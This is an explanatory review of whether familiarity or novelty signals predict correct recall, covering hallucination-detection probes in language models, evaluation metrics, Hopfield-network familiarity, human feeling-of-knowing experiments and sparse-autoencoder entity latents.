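# Do familiarity and novelty signals in neural networks predict whether recalled content is correct?

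## Familiarity, recall and accuracy, and how their link is measured

A *familiarity signal* is any quantity, computed from a neural network's internal state or output, that is higher for inputs that resemble its training data. The same quantity is also a *novelty signal*, since lower values indicate less familiar inputs. Researchers have tried to use such signals to predict whether a language model's answer to a factual question is correct. This is reasonable because models make fewer mistakes about subjects that their training data cover heavily. Although this link holds on average, it can fail for an individual answer.

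A model given the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of" may answer "Chicago" instead of Honolulu, because Obama's name and Chicago occur together so often in the training data that the link between them can override the correct one. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, compare this example with a prompt about Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has stored nothing and for whom it may answer "Portland". Both answers would be hallucinations, meaning fluent answers that are false or unsupported. A familiarity signal can help detect the Portland error, but it misses the Chicago error, which Cheang and colleagues call an associated hallucination, because Obama's name is so common in training text that almost any familiarity signal will be high.

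The trouble is that "familiar" runs together four different questions:

- Did the training data contain this input?
- Is the subject known, in the sense that the model links the name to a good deal of correct information?
- Is this particular fact stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts?
- Is the answer true?

A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the next. For example, a model may not retain a fact that was in its training data. *LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training text, shows that models both learn and forget frequent facts more often than rare ones. Detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, can at most help answer the question about training data.

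*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives an example of a model recognizing a subject without recalling facts about it. Li had for years asked new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could identify the contest but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real titles from the 2023 edition. GPT-4o did know of the contest, but that familiarity was no guide to whether the challenge names it gave were correct. Li's benchmark also accounts for the opposite problem, in which a model answers correctly without knowing the subject. When a question asks for a computer scientist's field, the model must also name a real paper, system, employer or co-author, because a plausible field is easy to guess.

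A model may fail to recall a stored fact when a question requires it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models correctly gave the relevant facts about scientists when asked for them one at a time, then failed a question that depended on those facts. The information stored in the weights may also be false or out of date, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with a reference answer, whatever the training data contained.

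All of this concerns *recalled content*, which a model produces from its weights alone. Many systems instead have the model answer from a *retrieved passage*, a document fetched from an outside store. The passage and the weights can disagree. Ferrando and colleagues describe experiments with prompts of the form "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital ..." Some components of the model push towards London, the answer in the text, and others towards Warsaw, the answer in the weights. Researchers can change the model's answer by amplifying either group. Poland is equally familiar whichever answer the model gives, so the subject's familiarity cannot show which source the answer came from or whether that source was right.

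### Tokens, hidden states and probes

A language model first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. A token's vector after a given layer is its *hidden state* at that layer. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state.

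Every layer works by addition. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the hidden state of token *i* at layer *ℓ* is

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The term *a* is the contribution of *attention*, the only part of the network that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights only to that token's position and earlier ones, then copies over a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. The term *m* comes from a feed-forward network (also called an MLP), which processes one token at a time and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

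Researchers train *probes* to read information from a model's hidden states. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, which computes σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the hidden state, *w* and *b* are learned, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. To build a probe for correctness, researchers run the model on many questions, label each answer right or wrong, fit *w* and *b* on some of the questions and test the probe on the rest. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states into many separate directions, can find candidate signals without such labels.

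A successful probe shows that hidden states correlate with labels. Ferrando and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses the information. Testing whether it does requires an intervention such as *steering*, in which the experimenter adds a multiple of some direction to the hidden state during a run and observes how the output changes.

### The three stages of factual recall

Geva and colleagues worked out how a stored fact becomes an answer in two older models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). They took about 1,200 prompts per model, each with a subject and a relation, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only those the model completed correctly. Their account has three stages, as Cheang and colleagues later restate it.

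1. In the early layers, feed-forward networks enrich the hidden state at the subject's last token with information about the subject.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt.
3. The upper layers extract the attribute that the prompt asks for, and the model outputs it.

The evidence for enrichment comes from converting hidden states into vocabulary words partway through the network. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the last token of "Iron Man" yields "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". Across subjects, close to half of the top 50 words at that position also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, far more than at other positions. To test transfer, Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, and the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other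 words of the prompt lowered it by 35–45%. This effect occurred at earlier layers, which suggests that the relation reaches the last token before the subject does. Attention heads performed the final extraction in about 70% of cases.

Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the hidden state at "Obama" in "Barack Obama was born in the city of" depends only on the name. It would be identical if the sentence continued "is married to". A familiarity score read at that token therefore has the same value for every fact about Obama, so it cannot rank the facts the model gets right above those it gets wrong. A signal that could do so has to come from later in the prompt or from the answer.

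*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads", which are attention heads that promote answers that fit the relation, largely regardless of the subject. This is one reason why a model asked for the birthplace of a person it doesn't recognize produces a city rather than gibberish.

Later work complicates this account. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied 2,000 correctly completed prompts in each of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They copied the subject's hidden state from one layer into all the layers above it, and looked for the earliest layer from which the model still gave the right answer. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. Retrieving the fact took several layers, often with gaps between them, and for about 80% of facts a second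 set of layers could also retrieve it. The information also gathers at different tokens. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that when the subject is a single token, the next word of the prompt plays a larger part in recall. A probe fixed to one layer and one token can therefore miss information that the model has elsewhere, so a poor result from it is only weak evidence that the information is absent.

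### AUROC, calibration and risk-coverage

The usual measure of how well a score assigned to each answer separates right answers from wrong ones is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It depends only on the order of the scores and equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect ranking.

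*Calibration* concerns scores that claim to be probabilities. Of the answers with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be right. The common summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a study of small models answering from retrieved text, gives it in this form:

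$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{mid}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *B<sub>m</sub>* is a bin, *n* is the number of answers, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and mid is the bin's midpoint. Other versions use the bin's average score instead of its midpoint.

The *risk-coverage curve* suits a system that may abstain, or decline to answer. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) defines coverage as the fraction of inputs the system answers and selective risk as the average loss on those inputs, which is the error rate when answers are either right or wrong. Raising the score required for an answer lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, also lowers risk. The area under the curve summarizes this in one number, and smaller is better. Even a perfect score leaves some area, because a system that answers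 everything includes its errors. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore reports how much the area exceeds that of an ideal ranking, with which the system would abstain on every hallucination before abstaining on any correct answer.

### A signal that scores 0.85 and 0.5

To see how a pure familiarity signal scores on these measures, suppose a model answers one question about each of 200 subjects. It gets 5% of the questions right, by luck, for the 100 subjects it doesn't know, and 70% right for the 100 it does know. The signal correctly distinguishes known from unknown subjects every time but carries no other information.

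| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known subjects | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Unknown subjects | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| All subjects | 75 | 125 | 200 |

There are 75 × 125 = 9,375 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. In 70 × 95 = 6,650 of these pairs, the right answer concerns a known subject and the wrong one an unknown subject, so the signal ranks them correctly. In 5 × 30 = 150 pairs the reverse is true, and the signal ranks them incorrectly. The other 2,575 pairs are ties, which each count as half. The AUROC is therefore (6,650 + 1,287.5) / 9,375, or about 0.85, and many papers would report the signal as a good hallucination detector.

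Among the known subjects alone, all 70 × 30 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 and the signal cannot separate the 30 errors from the 70 correct answers. If users mostly ask about well-known things, they are more likely to see these errors than errors about unknown subjects.

Calibration does not expose the problem, because a signal that outputs 0.70 for known subjects and 0.05 for unknown ones would be perfectly calibrated here. The risk-coverage curve is more revealing. Answering every question gives an error rate of 62.5%. Declining all questions about unknown subjects halves coverage and lowers the error rate to 30%. With further abstention, the expected error rate stays at 30% because the signal gives every known subject the same score. An ideal ranking would reach zero errors at 37.5% coverage.

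The AUROC of 0.85 also depends on which questions are included. With the same model and signal but 20 unknown subjects instead of 100, it drops to about 0.69. People often recommend AUROC because it doesn't depend on the ratio of right to wrong answers, but this is true only if the make-up of each group stays the same, and adding obscure subjects changes both groups.

The percentages are invented but plausible. When Cheang and colleagues sorted subjects into three bands by Wikipedia page views, Llama 3 8B was correct about 5% of the time in the lowest band and 52% in the highest.

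### Added value over a baseline

One remedy is to score the signal within groups where familiarity hardly varies. The strictest version compares several attempts at the same question, so differences between questions can't affect the score. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does this with the within-problem AUC, which measures how often a passing attempt scores higher than a failing attempt at the same problem. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows, for reasoning tasks, how much this control can matter. It closely reconstructed a published result in which hidden states early in a run seemed to predict success, and found that the prediction fell to chance within a problem because the signal had been tracking which problems were hard.

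The other remedy is to measure how much the signal adds to information that is easier to obtain. Researchers can fit a predictor on that information alone, fit it again with the signal included, and report the difference in performance. For a familiarity signal, the obvious baseline is *popularity*, meaning how often people look up or write about the entity (the named person, place or work) in a question. Popularity can be measured without access to the model, and it can predict correctness very well. In Cheang and colleagues' data, page views alone reached an AUROC of 0.87 at separating correct answers from errors with no strong learned link to the subject. A probe's score on that task is evidence of something beyond popularity only if it exceeds 0.87.

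Page views are only a proxy for what the training data contained. *LMEnt* found that the number of training passages mentioning both the subject and the answer tracked performance better than page views did. Popularity also relates to performance differently across models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about an entity. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced 47% of the reference facts for popular entities and 34% for obscure ones, but 62% of its statements about popular entities were correct, compared with 69% for obscure ones. For DeepSeek V3.2, both shares rose with popularity.

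Question difficulty could also explain a probe's success, and it can partly be predicted from the question's wording. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) gave the questions to a separate network of 22.7 million parameters, far too small to hold much knowledge, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Without access to Llama's internal state, the classifier reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets by picking up cues such as the topic and whether the question offered two options. On ParaRel, a set of short factual prompts, a probe on Llama's hidden states scored 0.89 and the outside classifier 0.83, a lead of 0.06. When training and test topics differed, the probe fell to 0.70 and the classifier to 0.58, but the probe's lead doubled to 0.13. That lead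 is the relevant evidence on whether hidden states contain information beyond what the question's text provides. It is a rough measure, because subtracting one AUROC from another assumes that the two kinds of information add up. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tests the combination directly. For a model with 4 billion parameters, a text baseline scored 0.78, a probe scored 0.81, and combining the two improved on the baseline by 0.04.

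Benchmarks can leak the answer as well. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, four of which put a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of the four, HaluEval, a simple measure of word overlap between the answers reached 0.98 without any access to the model. When models wrote their answers freely, two probes trained on labelled examples reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, a question-answering set, but every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, where the answers draw on retrieved passages. Poor data splits can also inflate a probe's score. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier results on the same model were too high partly because variants of the same source item were in both the training and the test data.

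In some models, hidden states still predict correctness better than a demanding baseline does. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, wrote 784 questions covering well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training cutoff. The obscure facts were included because, with only easy old questions and recent ones, a probe for correctness could succeed just by detecting the date. Kazei scored each probe by its lead over the best of four predictors that saw only the question's text and labels, one of which was told the difficulty category. For Qwen3-1.7B, the lead was 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, within the noise, and the probe did worse than the baseline on obscure questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, on balanced samples from the public question sets PopQA and TriviaQA, the lead was 21 to 25 points, and a probe trained on one question set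 kept most of its signal when applied to another without refitting. Size does not seem to explain the difference, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did about as poorly as the smaller one. Kazei suggests the explanation lies in Llama 3's later training, which included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly.

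## Recognition without recall in associative networks and human memory

People often recognize a face but can't recall the person's name or where they met. Psychologists call the sense of having encountered something before *familiarity*, and retrieving details about it *recollection*. GPT-4o showed a similar gap between the two with the Hackergame contest. The gap also appears in a network simple enough that a short calculation on paper gives the size of the gap.

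### Recall in a Hopfield network

The *Hopfield network*, which the physicist John Hopfield introduced in 1982, has *N* units, each with a connection to every other. A unit is either on (+1) or off (−1), and a *pattern* specifies the state of every unit. To store *P* patterns, written ξ<sup>1</sup> to ξ<sup>P</sup>, one sets the weight of the connection between units *i* and *j* to

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\xi_i^{\mu}\,\xi_j^{\mu}\quad (i\neq j),\qquad w_{ii}=0$$

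Each pattern raises the weight between two units if they are in the same state and lowers it if they differ. This is a *Hebbian* rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together.

The network recalls a pattern by starting from an incomplete or corrupted version and updating its units one at a time. Each unit computes the weighted sum of its inputs, *h<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*, where *x<sub>j</sub>* is the current state of unit *j*, then becomes +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. When the network holds few patterns, it usually settles into the stored pattern closest to the starting point, filling in the missing parts.

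But the patterns interfere with one another. Even if the network starts from a perfect copy of ξ<sup>1</sup>, each unit's input is the correct value plus noise from the other patterns, with a standard deviation of about √(*P*/*N*). With 1,000 units and 138 patterns, the noise is 0.37, and about 0.4% of the units receive an input with the wrong sign. Storing many more patterns causes these errors to produce further errors until the network's state no longer resembles the pattern. *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks* (2017) recounts Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky's calculation that this collapse occurs at about 0.138*N* for random patterns. Past that load, the network goes from retaining nearly all its patterns to retaining nearly none.

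### Energy as a familiarity signal

Every state of the network has an *energy*:

$$E(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,x_i\,x_j$$

Updating a unit never raises the energy *E*, so recall moves the network toward lower energy, and stored patterns usually lie at low points. In *High capacity neural networks for familiarity discrimination*, Bogacz, Brown and Giraud-Carrier (1999) proposed using the energy to tell old patterns from new ones without recall. Their method sets the units to the pattern being tested, computes *E* once, and calls the pattern familiar if *E* is low enough.

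Bogacz, Brown and Giraud-Carrier (2001), in *Model of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex*, derive how well this works. Substituting the weights into the energy of a stored pattern gives two sums:

$$E(\xi^1) = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i\neq j}(\xi_i^1\xi_j^1)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{\mu=2}^{P}\sum_{i\neq j}\xi_i^1\xi_j^1\xi_i^{\mu}\xi_j^{\mu}$$

The first sum is the pattern's own contribution. It has almost *N*² terms, all equal to 1, so it lowers the energy by about *N*/2. The second is interference from the other patterns. If the patterns are random, its roughly *N*²*P* terms are +1 or −1 with equal probability and average zero. Swapping *i* and *j* gives the same term again, so there are really *N*²*P*/2 different terms, each counted twice. Their sum has a standard deviation of 2√(*N*²*P*/2), or *N*√(2*P*), and dividing by 2*N* leaves √(*P*/2). For a new random pattern, only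 the interference remains, so its energy averages zero with the same amount of noise. Measured in standard deviations, the separation between old and new patterns is therefore

$$d = \frac{N/2}{\sqrt{P/2}} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{2P}}$$

In a network with 1,000 units and 20,000 stored patterns, old patterns have an average energy of −500 and new ones average 0, with a standard deviation of 100. The two groups are therefore 5 standard deviations apart, even though the network holds about 145 times as many patterns as it could recall. A threshold halfway between them, at −250, would misclassify about 0.6% of each group.

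The table gives the results of these formulas for other loads. The second column is the share of units whose input has the correct sign when the network starts from a perfect copy of a stored pattern. The last column is the AUROC for separating stored patterns from new ones.

| Stored patterns (*N* = 1,000) | Units with correct input | Recall | Separation *d* | AUROC, old against new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
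| 100 | 99.9% | works | 70.7 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 84% | fails | 22.4 | 1.000 |
| 20,000 | 59% | fails | 5.0 | 0.9998 |
| 500,000 | 52% | fails | 1.0 | 0.76 |

With 20,000 patterns, each unit's input is right only slightly more often than chance. Recall requires nearly every unit to be right, so it fails at the first step. The energy sums the evidence from all 1,000 units, so their small biases toward the right answer add up while much of the noise cancels. The energy therefore distinguishes stored patterns from new ones almost perfectly, even though the network can't reproduce any of the stored patterns at this load.

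Bogacz and colleagues estimate that the network can judge familiarity for 0.023*N*² patterns, or 23,000 here, with 99% of decisions correct. Cortes, Greve and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory*, reach the higher figure of *N*²/2, or 500,000, because they set the limit where the separation falls to one standard deviation, which is a weak signal, as the table's last row shows. Under either criterion, doubling the number of units doubles the capacity for recall and quadruples the capacity for familiarity. Cortes and colleagues attribute this difference to familiarity requiring one bit of information per pattern (old or new), whereas recall requires the whole pattern.

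The timing of the measurement also matters. In simulations by Cortes and colleagues, the energies of old and new patterns became similar after each unit had updated four or five times. By then the network has moved towards a low-energy state whatever it started from. The energy of the input can therefore show whether the input is old, but the low energy of the final state is no evidence that this state is a stored pattern.

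### Familiarity without an exact match

An input can also have low energy without matching any stored pattern. The *overlap* between the current state and a stored pattern is the average of *x<sub>i</sub>*ξ<sub>i</sub> over all units, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated patterns. Apart from a constant, the energy is −*N*/2 times the sum of the squared overlaps with all the stored patterns. For a new random pattern, this sum averages *P*/*N*, because chance overlaps are small but rarely exactly zero. A pattern therefore falls below the energy threshold of −*N*/4, and counts as familiar, when its sum exceeds this average by more than 0.5.

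Small errors therefore go unnoticed. If 10% of a stored pattern's units are wrong, the overlap is 0.8 and its square is 0.64, which is usually enough for the altered version to count as familiar. This tolerance is useful when a familiar object appears from a new angle, but it also means the signal can't confirm the details. Reversing a stored pattern, by changing every +1 to −1 and every −1 to +1, gives an overlap of −1 and the same energy as the original. Bogacz and colleagues expect this error to be absent from the brain, because only a minority of neurons there respond to any one stimulus.

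Several partial matches can also add up to a false match. People make a similar error in the *Deese-Roediger-McDermott task*. They hear a list of related words, such as "sugar", "taste", "sour" and "chocolate", and later say that "sweet" was on the list when it wasn't. Bogacz and colleagues imitated this with a model of the perirhinal cortex, a temporal lobe region involved in recognizing objects. The model computes something close to the Hopfield energy. They generated a random pattern of 50 bits and stored 15 other patterns that each shared 20% of their bits with it. The model classified the original pattern, which it had never stored, as familiar in 62.4% of 1,000 runs, within the range of people's false alarm rates.

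The overlap formula roughly explains this. If the remaining bits match only by chance, each stored pattern has an average overlap of 0.2 with the missing one. The squared overlap then averages 0.056, compared with 0.02 for an unrelated pattern of 50 bits, an excess of 0.036. Fifteen such patterns give a total excess of 0.54, just over the 0.5 required, while three would give about 0.11. Short lists don't produce the illusion in people either. Some evidence suggests that the human error has a similar source. Amnesic patients with damage to the medial temporal lobes make fewer false alarms to the related words than healthy people do, although they make more to unrelated ones.

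### Correlated patterns

The derivation above assumes random patterns, whose interference tends to cancel. Real inputs share features, and the interference from those features adds up. Bogacz, Brown and Giraud-Carrier, in *A Familiarity Discrimination Algorithm Inspired by Computations of the Perirhinal Cortex*, tested this with short passages from the first ten chapters of Luke's Gospel. They stored 447 passages in each network of 168 units, a load at which the formula for random patterns predicts 1% errors. The error rate was 67%, which is worse than guessing because they passed the passages that one network failed to recognize on to the next, so the hardest ones accumulated. Much of the correlation came from the standard computer code for text, in which, for example, the first bit of every letter is 0. When they gave each character a random code and then transformed the data to remove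 most of the remaining correlation, the error rate fell to 1.16%.

Even weak correlations between inputs can reduce the capacity of a familiarity network. Bogacz and Brown (2003), in *Comparison of Computational Models of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex*, simulated a Hebbian network with 200 neurons and found that an average correlation of 0.04 cut its capacity to less than a fifth of the value for uncorrelated inputs. The proportional loss is greater in larger networks. A correlation of 0.01 left about 90% of the capacity in a network of 100 neurons, 70% with 200 and 50% with 300.

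An *anti-Hebbian* learning rule largely avoids the problem. It weakens the connections from active inputs, so neurons respond less to a repeated stimulus. At a correlation of 0.04, the 200-neuron network with this rule kept almost 90% of its capacity. Bogacz and Brown explain that Hebbian learning reinforces the features that many stimuli share, whereas anti-Hebbian learning mostly stores what is distinctive about each stimulus. The learning rule, as well as the network's size, therefore affects how well familiarity identifies a particular item rather than its general type.

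A network's capacity matters for theories of the brain because human recognition memory is very large. In Standing (1973), people who had seen 10,000 pictures once each later picked out the ones they had seen with 83% accuracy. Bogacz and Brown estimated capacities for a network the size of the human perirhinal cortex, using a correlation close to one measured between neurons in monkeys. The anti-Hebbian version could recognize 1,000 to 10,000 times as many stimuli as the Hebbian ones, whose capacity was too small to explain human performance. The comparison is provisional because nobody has established that the recorded neurons supply the input to such a network.

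### The feeling of knowing

Recognizing a picture is a judgment about the picture itself, but people can also judge whether an answer they can't recall is somewhere in memory. Psychologists call this second judgment the *feeling of knowing*. (Researchers have also measured a comparable judgment in language models.) *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) describes the standard method, which Hart introduced in 1965. Participants try to recall the answer to a question. If they fail, they rate how likely they are to pick the correct answer from several options, and later they take that test. Hart thought the feeling came from a monitor with direct access to the stored memory, so people could detect an answer's presence even when they couldn't retrieve it.

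Its accuracy is moderate. Studies usually report it as a *gamma correlation*, which compares pairs of items, one that the participant later recognized and one that they didn't. If *C* is the number of pairs in which the recognized item had the higher rating and *D* the number in which it had the lower one, then

$$\gamma = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

In an experiment in Koriat's *How Do We Know That We Know?* (1993), the gamma correlation between feeling-of-knowing ratings and later recognition averaged 0.55. Gamma ignores ties, so when a recognized and an unrecognized item had different ratings, the recognized one was rated higher about 78% of the time. The AUROC, which includes ties, would be somewhat lower. The feeling of knowing thus predicts later recognition, but it favored the wrong item in about 22% of the untied pairs.

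### Cue familiarity

The main evidence against Hart's explanation comes from experiments that change the feeling of knowing without changing what people know. Reder (1987) had participants judge how common various words were, then asked them general-knowledge questions that contained some of those words. This exposure raised their initial feeling of knowing but not their chance of recalling or recognizing the answer. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found that seeing the cue beforehand raised the feeling for answers people had failed to recall, while seeing the answer beforehand generally had no effect. If people were detecting the stored answer, one would expect the opposite.

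Reder and Ritter (1992) found the same effect with arithmetic. Participants had to decide quickly whether they knew the answer to a problem or needed to calculate it. After practicing 25 + 39, they were more likely to say they knew the answer to 25 + 46 or 25 × 39, problems they had never seen. The parts of these problems were familiar, but the answers weren't in memory.

Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) had participants learn two lists of word pairs, in which the first word of each pair was the cue for recalling the second. The feeling of knowing was higher for the second list when its cues had also appeared in the first list. Repeating the answers didn't raise it. These experiments support the *cue-familiarity account*, in which the feeling reflects how familiar the cue is. But Koriat and Levy-Sadot point out that in one of the experiments, repeating the cues also made people produce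 more answers, both right and wrong. The feeling may have risen because more material came to mind.

### Accessibility

Koriat's *accessibility account* holds that people search for the answer and base their feeling of knowing on how much comes to mind and how easily, without being able to tell whether it is correct. In the 1993 experiment, participants studied a nonsense string of letters, recalled as many of the letters as they could, and rated their chance of recognizing the string among similar ones. Their ratings rose with both the number of correct letters and the number of incorrect letters they recalled. The total number of letters recalled, right or wrong, predicted recognition with a gamma of 0.58, about as well as the participants' ratings did.

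On this account, the feeling of knowing is usually accurate because most of what comes to mind is correct. It should therefore fail on questions that bring mostly wrong information to mind, and Koriat (1995) found a negative correlation between the feeling and later recognition for such deceptive questions. One of them asked Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in. Nobody answered correctly, and 42% gave a wrong answer, naming nine different states. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognizing the right state at 45% on average, but only 8% recognized it. Another group, asked about the less familiar College of William and Mary, gave no answers and correctly felt that they didn't know.

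### Familiarity first, accessibility later

The Yale example suggests that both accounts are partly right. A familiar name prompts a search, which then brings up plausible states. Koriat and Levy-Sadot tested this idea with 18 sets of four questions. One set asked for the composer and the choreographer of "Swan Lake" and of the obscure ballet "The Legend of Joseph". The choice of ballet affected how familiar the question was, while the choice of profession affected the number of candidate answers, since people can name more composers than choreographers.

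The experiment also had to separate familiarity from knowledge, because people normally know more about familiar things. Koriat and Levy-Sadot chose difficult questions whose answers a separate group had recalled about equally often for familiar subjects (roughly 8%) and unfamiliar ones (7%). Forty students then tried to answer the questions and rated their chance of picking the correct answer from four options, on a scale from 25% (guessing) to 100%.

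Familiar subjects received an average rating of 49%, compared with 33% for unfamiliar ones, despite the similar rates of recall. Questions with many candidate answers were also rated higher than those with few, 45% compared with 38%, but mainly when the subject was familiar. The questions with many candidates were easier, with recall of about 11% compared with 4%. Ease alone doesn't explain their higher ratings, though, because the difference in recall was just as large for unfamiliar subjects, where the ratings barely changed. Giving an answer had the largest effect. The average rating was 77% when the students had given an answer and 37% when they hadn't, even though they answered only 12% of the questions and only a quarter of those answers were correct.

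Familiarity and the number of candidates interacted when participants judged after a delay, but not when they had to judge immediately. This fits a sequence in which the familiarity of the question first determines whether a search begins, and the results of the search later affect the feeling. In *Metamemory in a familiar place*, Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues (2017) likewise treat the feeling as depending on both cue familiarity and partial information.

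These experiments deliberately break the usual link between familiarity and knowledge, so they don't imply that the feeling of knowing is useless in daily life. Koriat (1998), in *Metamemory*, concludes that the shortcuts behind it generally work but sometimes go badly wrong, which matters because people tend to trust the feeling. It may be better suited to guiding a memory search than to checking an answer. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a model by Callaway and colleagues (2024) in which the feeling of knowing helps people decide when to stop searching. Moderate accuracy may be enough for that purpose, because a false feeling of knowing only adds some search time.

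## How a language model registers that it knows a name

A familiar name can make people feel that they know an answer before they have retrieved it. Similarly, some signals inside a language model are active when it reads the name of someone it can recall facts about, and others are active when the name is unfamiliar. Changing these signals can change whether the model answers a question or declines. Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders.

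### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A hidden state can represent more properties than it has numbers, because a property usually corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of all the numbers, and directions can overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks each hidden state into a few directions chosen from a long list. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a version with two steps:

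$$a(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(xW_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = a(x)\,W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder first turns the hidden state *x* into a longer vector *a*(*x*), in which each entry is the activation of one *latent*. The JumpReLU function sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds that latent's threshold θ. With a threshold of 2, for example, 1.9 becomes 0 and 2.1 stays 2.1. The decoder then computes an approximation of the hidden state from these activations. Each latent *j* has a fixed direction *d<sub>j</sub>*, a row of *W*<sub>dec</sub>. If only latents 7 and 12 are active, with activations of 30 and 5, the approximation is 30*d*<sub>7</sub> + 5*d*<sub>12</sub> + *b*<sub>dec</sub>.

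Training adjusts the weights to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert a(x)\rVert_0$$

The first term measures the approximation error. The second counts the active latents, and λ sets the penalty for each one. This penalty makes the autoencoder describe each hidden state with few latents, and in practice many latents correspond to a recognizable concept. Researchers identify the concept afterwards from the texts that activate the latent, so the latent's name is their interpretation.

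The sparse autoencoder that Kazei used for Qwen3-1.7B (2025) has 32,768 latents, exactly 50 of which are active for any hidden state. It captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states Kazei studied, so searching its latents can miss information that the model has.

The latents' directions can also serve for steering, through the update

$$x^{\mathrm{new}} = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

which amounts to raising the activation of latent *j* by α. A negative α lowers it.

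### Latents for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues had the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 (2024) complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then ran sparse autoencoders on the hidden state at the last token of each name.

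To find latents that distinguish the two groups, they calculated a *separation score* for each one:

$$s^{\mathrm{known}} = f^{\mathrm{known}} - f^{\mathrm{unknown}}$$

Here *f* is the fraction of entities in a group for which the latent is active. For latents that detect unknown entities, the fraction for known entities is subtracted from the fraction for unknown ones. A latent that is active for 80% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones has a score of 0.7. Based only on whether the latent is active, its AUROC is (1 + 0.7)/2, or 0.85.

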